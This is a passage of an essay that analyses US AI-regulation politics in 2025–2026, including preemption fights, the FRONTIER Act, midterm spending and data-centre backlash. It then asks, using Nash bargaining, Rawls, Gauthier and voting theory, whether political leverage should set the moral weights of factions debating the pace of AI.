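Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts narrow majorities because proposers offer benefits only to the members whose votes they need. Most of these 99 votes required no such offers. Once the ban was certain to fail, senators had little reason to be seen defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin is therefore poor evidence of how many senators opposed preemption. Supporters of preemption soon tried again through the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections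 for Three Years* (2026).

### What the President could do without Congress

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

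None of these measures is a law passed by Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that neither the President nor an agency can override state law without such a law.

Voting-power indices can't measure the President's influence through executive action, because he needed no votes to take it. The action makes more sense as an attempt to change the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. If Congress passed nothing, a state that regulated AI would now risk a lawsuit and a loss of funds.

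The pressure appears to have worked in some states. Colorado faced lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, it replaced its AI law with one that EPIC considers much weaker, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. In Utah, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But the bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so resisting the White House evidently did not ruin his political career.

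### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a trade much like the one between the safety and industry blocs. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to accept outside audits every six months.

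Groups outside the trade objected. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, also rejected preemption, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's safety framework the best federal proposal so far, but thought preemption made the draft as a whole do more harm than good.

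On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

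The federal duties that companies would accept in exchange depend on their size:

- Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish the capabilities and risks of each new model at this scale.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit.
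- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its precautions continuously.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the risk remained.

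Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, admitted that the bill was imperfect but argued for something that could "actually pass this Congress" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Republicans controlled the House but had only 53 senators, so they needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. If each party voted as a bloc, neither could pass a law alone, so each had a power index of one half. The 2025 ban had needed only Republican votes, while the FRONTIER Act needed votes from both parties, which fits the shrinking scope of preemption.

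House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. House members left to campaign without voting on the bill.

In the Senate, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on a separate safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that their talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that they expected no committee action before the election. Baron and Ferejohn's model doesn't predict this standstill, because in it the first proposal always passes. The proposer knows what its partner will accept, and delay only wastes value.

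Both parties' optimism about the election could explain the delay. Suppose the party that controls Congress afterwards can get 0.7 of the value of a deal and leave 0.3 to the other. Democrats who see an 80% chance of winning expect 0.62, which is worth 0.56 today if δ is 0.9. Republicans who see a 70% chance of keeping control expect 0.58, worth 0.52 today. Together they want 1.08 from a deal worth 1, so they wait. Here differing forecasts prevent a deal, whereas in an earlier example they made a deal on a safety test possible. There is no direct evidence that either party reasoned this way. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two sides had not agreed on the bill.

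### Money in the midterms

Factions can also spend money to change who has the votes. Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, did this in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

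| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Most of the money went to the primaries, according to federal filings that Sledge (2026) analysed for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. In its summary of his findings, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash.

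Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress and lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. One race isn't enough to tell whether the attacks worked better than the support or voters preferred another candidate. Bores said the spending helped draw attention to AI as an issue.

We learn even less from the number of winning candidates, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. When it backed a candidate in real trouble, the results were poor. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

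Research offers some support for focusing on primaries. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments and found that, on average, campaign contact and advertising persuaded almost nobody in general elections. They found effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future also considered its money more effective in primaries.

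Donors also can't hold a winning candidate to a bargain. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. The threat of future spending may influence legislators more than past support does. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money.

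The money probably has the most effect when a group wants to block a law. The law's supporters have to win over the House, 60 senators and the President, while its opponents only have to block it at one of those stages, or gain enough influence at one to weaken the text.

### A new majority with the old veto holders

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote.

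Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the election. But if each party acts as a bloc and the President sides with the Republicans, each party still has a power index of one half, because neither can pass most laws alone. Before the election, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators. Now Democrats need four Republican senators and the President's signature. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

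Baron and Ferejohn's model is more useful here, because the Democrats have gained the power to propose. Trahan used that power before January. On 19 November she published a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

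The new terms favour the proposer's side, as the model predicts, but they may leave too little for the side whose votes she still needs. In July, companies would have accepted audits in return for a single set of rules. Under a floor, they would accept the audits and could still face stricter state laws. A floor would not provide the consistent national standard that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, described in December as the industry's aim (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

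The industry and the Democrats are also divided internally, which an index that treats each party as one voter does not capture. According to Parekh, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that leaves states free to go further. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Since the election, some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

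The election also changed what happens if Congress passes nothing. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments, so more states are likely to pass strict AI laws. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom had warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Companies that want uniform rules now have more to lose if talks fail, so they might accept terms they would have refused in July. Supporters of strict rules can hold out for more because a failure would now hurt them less.

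The outgoing Republican majority therefore has a reason to settle quickly. On the earlier numbers, if Democrats are certain to propose next year, waiting is worth 0.63 to them and 0.27 to the Republicans. Any deal that gives Democrats between 0.63 and 0.73 is better for both parties than waiting. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, and that he spoke in November of considerable progress. At the start of December he had still not agreed to Trahan's changes.

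## Do moral weights track political leverage, and should they?

The November election gave supporters of strict AI rules more leverage in Congress, but it didn't make their arguments better. An uncertain person's bargaining weights are her credences, so she changes them only when she changes her mind about the merits. When factions bargain, someone has to decide what the weights should measure.

### Four meanings of a bargaining weight

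The weight of a faction's view could measure how likely the view is to be true, how many people hold it, how much the people affected stand to gain or lose, or how much power its holders have. The table applies the Nash solution to the three-option example, with the disagreement point at (0, 0) and illustrative weights for each meaning:

| What the weights measure | Speed group | Delay group | Nash solution |
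|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bounded pause |
| Number of supporters | 0.25 | 0.75 | 83% pause, 17% long halt |
| Stakes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 33% pause, 67% long halt |
| Power | 0.8 | 0.2 | 33% fast development, 67% pause |

The weights for stakes come from the earlier illustrative figures, on which a year's delay loses 62 million lives and saves 540 million, 500 million of them those of future people. If only people now alive count, the delay saves 40 million, the weights become about 0.6 and 0.4, and the solution is the pause. So we can't measure the stakes until we decide whether future people count, which is what the two groups disagree about. Weighting by stakes also requires a common scale for both groups' gains and losses, which the Nash solution was meant to avoid.

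Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same lottery whatever they measure. If they are a person's credences, she has a moral reason to accept the result, because it reflects her own assessment of the arguments. If they measure power, the delay group could double its weight by finding a rich donor. The bargaining solution would then change from a lottery to an outright pause, even though nobody had learned anything about which policy is right. The groups might still have a pragmatic reason to accept a lottery based on power, such as avoiding a damaging fight, but a pragmatic reason to accept the lottery doesn't make it fair.

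### Leverage with equal weights

Giving both groups equal weight doesn't remove the effect of leverage, because it also works through the disagreement point. Suppose failed talks would be worth 0.6 to the speed group and 0.1 to the delay group. If f is the chance of fast development in a lottery between fast development and the pause, the Nash product is

(0.1 + 0.3f) × (0.6 − 0.7f)

This is highest when f is about 26%. The lottery is worth 0.78 to the speed group and 0.52 to the delay group. Weights of 0.78 and 0.22 would give the same result if failed talks were worth nothing to either group. Someone who saw only the final deal couldn't tell whether the speed group had the more plausible view or just less to lose if the talks failed.

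The table shows how the solution changes with the outcome of failed talks:

| If talks fail | Value of failure | Nash solution with equal weights | Value of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | (0, 0) | Bounded pause | (0.70, 0.70) |
| Development continues under some limits | (0.6, 0.1) | 26% fast development, 74% pause | (0.78, 0.52) |
| 30% chance of a long halt, otherwise fast development | (0.7, 0.3) | 29% fast development, 71% pause | (0.79, 0.50) |
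| 10% chance of a long halt, otherwise fast development | (0.9, 0.1) | 76% fast development, 24% pause | (0.93, 0.17) |
| Fast development for certain | (1, 0) | Fast development | (1, 0) |

If failed talks are certain to lead to fast development, the speed group has nothing to gain from talks and won't agree to any chance of a pause. So pause advocates have to make failure worse for that group before they can bargain. In this example, each percentage point they add to the chance that failure leads to a long halt adds about 2.4 points to the chance of a pause in the deal. Once the chance of a halt reaches 42%, the groups agree on the pause outright.

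Making failure worse for the speed group also moves the solution toward a pause more effectively than making failure better for the delay group. Starting from (0.6, 0.1), the solution becomes an outright pause if the speed group's value falls by 0.16, to 0.44, or if the delay group's value rises by 0.37, to 0.47.

A threat can help the group that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt both sides. If the delay group changes the outcome of failure from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.4, 0), perhaps by threatening a ruinous legal battle, it gets the whole pause, worth 0.7 instead of the original deal's 0.52. But talks sometimes fail, and if the threat creates more than about a 26% chance of failure, the delay group would have done better to take the original deal.

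### Is it fair to reward a good threat?

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite thought game theory could help people settle disputes fairly. In a lecture published in 1955, he imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live in adjoining flats with thin walls and are free to play only during the same hour each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and each most wants to play while the other is silent. Matthew would rather they both played than neither did, while Luke would rather neither did. Braithwaite calculated that out of every 43 evenings, Matthew should play on 26 and Luke on 17.

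Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, so he has less to lose if they fail to agree. The same reasoning would favour accelerationists who don't much fear a race over pause advocates who think it could kill everyone, because a group would get less the more it feared the talks failing.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected the idea that a just division could depend on people's threat advantage, meaning how well they can intimidate others. He thought bargaining could produce a fair result only if it started from a fair position. He proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows her own place in society or what she values most.

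Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance wouldn't know whether she was an investor, a patient waiting for a cure or a child who might live through a catastrophe. She would have no threats to make and no one to bargain with, since everyone else would reason as she did. Rawls's method thus replaces the factions with something close to one uncertain person. But it only shows what the factions should agree to, and a company in a strong position can refuse to reason this way.

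David Gauthier defended bargaining as the basis of morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are the limits on self-interest that rational people would accept because everyone gains from them. In his account, the fair bargain minimises the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a share of the most that person could have hoped to gain. With two parties, this gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention that solution among several alternatives to the Nash solution, but don't apply any of them to moral uncertainty.

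Gauthier's formula alone wouldn't help the delay group. Starting from (0.6, 0.1), it gives a 34% chance of fast development, compared with 26% under the Nash solution. But his restriction on the starting point would protect the group, because it excludes anything a party gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that party's absence. A laboratory therefore couldn't demand a better deal by threatening to expose everyone to a dangerous system.

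But both sides could appeal to this condition. A pause advocate can say that the laboratory imposes a risk that people wouldn't face if the laboratory didn't exist. An accelerationist can say that a ban leaves patients worse off than they would be if its supporters didn't exist. To decide between them, we would need to know how likely the AI is to cause a catastrophe or produce a cure, and whether people have a right to build it.

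A more modest approach is to let leverage limit the possible deals without rewarding it any further. Each group must get at least what it would get from failure, or it will reject the deal. If failure is worth (0.6, 0.1), an impartial mediator could recommend the bounded pause, which is worth 0.7 to each group. If failure is worth (0.8, 0.1), the speed group won't accept the pause. The mediator could then recommend a one-third chance of fast development, the smallest concession that leaves the speed group no worse off than failure. The Nash solution would raise that chance to about 60%, so the speed group may refuse the mediator's terms if it expects to get more by bargaining hard.

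### Equal votes and the evidence from numbers

Democracies set the weights differently, by giving each person one vote. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that because people disagree about the common good and tend to misjudge each other's interests, giving them an equal say is a way to treat them publicly as equals. His argument doesn't assume that everyone is equally likely to be right.

In the Nash model of one person's uncertainty, ten copies of a theory have no more influence than the original, but in a democracy ten citizens who hold the same view have ten votes, because each of them has a claim to be heard. Giving people equal weight therefore gives popular views more weight than unpopular ones, however good the arguments for either are.

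Popularity can also be evidence of truth. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 55% chance of answering correctly. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the voters form 11 equal blocs, each following a different commentator who independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 63% of the time. If all 1,001 people vote independently but each has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will almost always be wrong.

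Voters are probably good judges of how much risk they would accept for a longer life. We have less reason to expect them to do better than chance at estimating the risk from superintelligence, and many of them rely on the same few sources. A large majority for slower AI is therefore better evidence of how much risk people will accept than of how dangerous AI is.

A group's power is evidence for its views only if it gained that power by being right. The leading laboratories grew partly because they correctly predicted that larger models would be more capable, so their forecasts about the next models deserve some weight. But investors will fund a view that implies large returns whether or not it is true. And success in building AI isn't evidence that someone is right about how much future generations matter.

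### Public opinion and the pace of AI

In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

Federal policy has gone the other way. Trump has opposed a slowdown, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). By the start of December, Congress had passed no law to slow frontier development, and Trump had tried to weaken state AI laws.

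CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in a survey from the same month wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. A government could satisfy both wishes if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to allow a short delay. Otherwise it would have to choose, and it couldn't learn from the survey which wish matters more to people.

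Most people's fears about AI are also more immediate than extinction. In an October poll for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Still, a third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But someone who mainly worries about jobs might be satisfied with retraining or compensation, which would do nothing to make superintelligence safer.

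Unlike voting, answering a poll takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. The midterm elections a few weeks later were a better test of whether people cared enough about AI to act on it.

### What voters rejected in November

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report these figures in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* and add that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Lau and colleagues describe the poll as covering AI as well as data centres, and think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

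When people voted directly on the issue, they approved 40 of 41 local measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). One measure imposed a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These votes bypassed the legislators, donors and veto holders who can block a federal law, and policy followed opinion almost at once.

The issue's effect on the congressional results is harder to judge. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports on a survey of about 80,000 voters, most of whom named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten said they voted to express opposition to Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still largely voted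 for Republican candidates, so other issues evidently mattered more to many of them.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records that favoured AI. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. If most did, we can learn little from the losers' records.

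People oppose data centres mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In an August survey by researchers writing in Talking Points Memo, 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings also represent fears about losing jobs and paying more for energy.

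Even so, this opposition could give pause advocates some of the leverage they lack. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with tough positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all important places to build them. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium. If Congress fails to act, companies may now find it harder to get the computing power they need, so inaction is worth less to them than it was before the election.

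Pause advocates can't fully control this leverage, because it depends on people with other aims. A company could win over many local opponents by paying for its own electricity and water, and then train its models as fast as before. It could also build in another state or abroad.

Politicians sometimes respond to public opinion before an election, but voters may not trust them. Greg Abbott, the governor whom Hinojosa defeated, had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Hinojosa said the pause was "in name only".

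### Whose preferences become policy?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated the views of people with middle and high incomes, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Once they accounted for the views of people with high incomes and the interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect.

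Critics point out that people with middle and high incomes usually want the same thing. In Gilens and Page's data, majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that the rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle group on 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's statistical method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens.

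Gilens and Page reply that getting what you want because richer people want it too isn't the same as having influence. If the rich changed their minds, the middle group might start to lose. This is a fair point, but it requires separating the effects of two sets of opinions that rarely differ, and their critics think the method is weakest at this.

In 2024 Ruben Mathisen, Wouter Schakel and colleagues reported that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, as in the US, follows the views of richer citizens more closely. Campaigns in these countries rely much less on private money than American ones do, so donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Richer people also vote more, and politicians tend to come from similar backgrounds.

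Another of Gilens and Page's results may matter more for the pace of AI. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. The American system makes it hard to pass anything, which helps whichever side prefers the status quo, and on AI that is the side that wants speed. So although 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, the absence of a federal law to slow it doesn't show that the industry has captured Congress. Gilens and Page also allowed four years for a change, so it is too early to judge by their standard.

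### People without leverage

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. They can't vote in its elections, though a catastrophe caused by an American laboratory could kill them. In the earlier example, a year's delay would save 40 million living people, of whom only about 1.7 million would be Americans. A U.S. government that counted only its own citizens would ignore most of the benefit. Foreign governments can represent some of the others in negotiations, but a country without chips, laboratories or a powerful ally has little leverage.

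Future people have even less leverage, since they can't vote, pay or protest. Gauthier accepted that the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, because they can do nothing for us in return. He tried to include later generations indirectly, through a chain in which each generation overlaps and cooperates with the next. But extinction would end the chain, and people who never existed could not complain that anyone had broken an agreement.

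Equal votes for everyone who might ever live would go too far in the other direction. If we expect 100 billion future people, they would outnumber the 8 billion alive today by more than twelve to one and could win every vote. Someone alive now would also have to vote on their behalf. A pause advocate would say future people want us to be careful, and an accelerationist would say they want the wealth and medicine that faster progress would bring. We can't settle the matter by asking what a fixed group of future people would prefer, because which people will exist depends partly on what we choose.

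Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in a 2023 paper that longtermists should ask less of democratic governments than longtermism implies. A government that fully accepted longtermism might impose heavy sacrifices on its citizens for people who don't yet exist, and voters would reject that. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what present citizens gain, already supports far more spending to prevent catastrophes. They estimate that for less than $400 billion, the US could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

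That reduction would save about 340,000 Americans in expectation, at a cost of less than $1.2 million each. US agencies routinely value a life saved at more than $10 million, so on this estimate the spending is well worth its cost even if future people are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists can also ask for modest extra measures, such as refuges that would help humanity recover from a disaster, because many citizens care somewhat about the future.

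Their approach works best when concern for living people and concern for future people support the same policy. The pace of AI is a harder case because delay would also lead to deaths. On the earlier illustrative figures, the two concerns conflict for anyone who puts the risk of launching today between about 0.6% and 8%. In that range, a longtermist who used only ordinary cost-benefit arguments would have to stop arguing for delay. She could still ask voters to sacrifice something for later generations, but as Bostrom notes, governments mostly put their present citizens first.

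Several countries have created offices to represent future people. In 2001 Israel's parliament set up a commission that could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which gave it some power to delay legislation. Parliament did not appoint a new commissioner after the first one's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the office. Hungary created a commissioner in 2008 with strong powers to investigate environmental harm, then replaced the post with a weaker one in 2012 as part of a wider reorganisation of its ombudsmen. Both offices depended on legislators who answered only to living voters, though two cases aren't enough to show that legislators abolish or weaken such offices because they are strong.

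Wales has kept its Future Generations Commissioner, which a 2015 law created. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations, but can't veto their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much difference Howe made.

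But when residents tried to use the same law to stop a school closure, a High Court judge refused to let the challenge proceed, describing the law's duties as general and aspirational. A commissioner with similar powers could publicly object to a reckless AI project and make a government explain itself. If talks failed and the government went ahead anyway, she would have no way to make it worse off.
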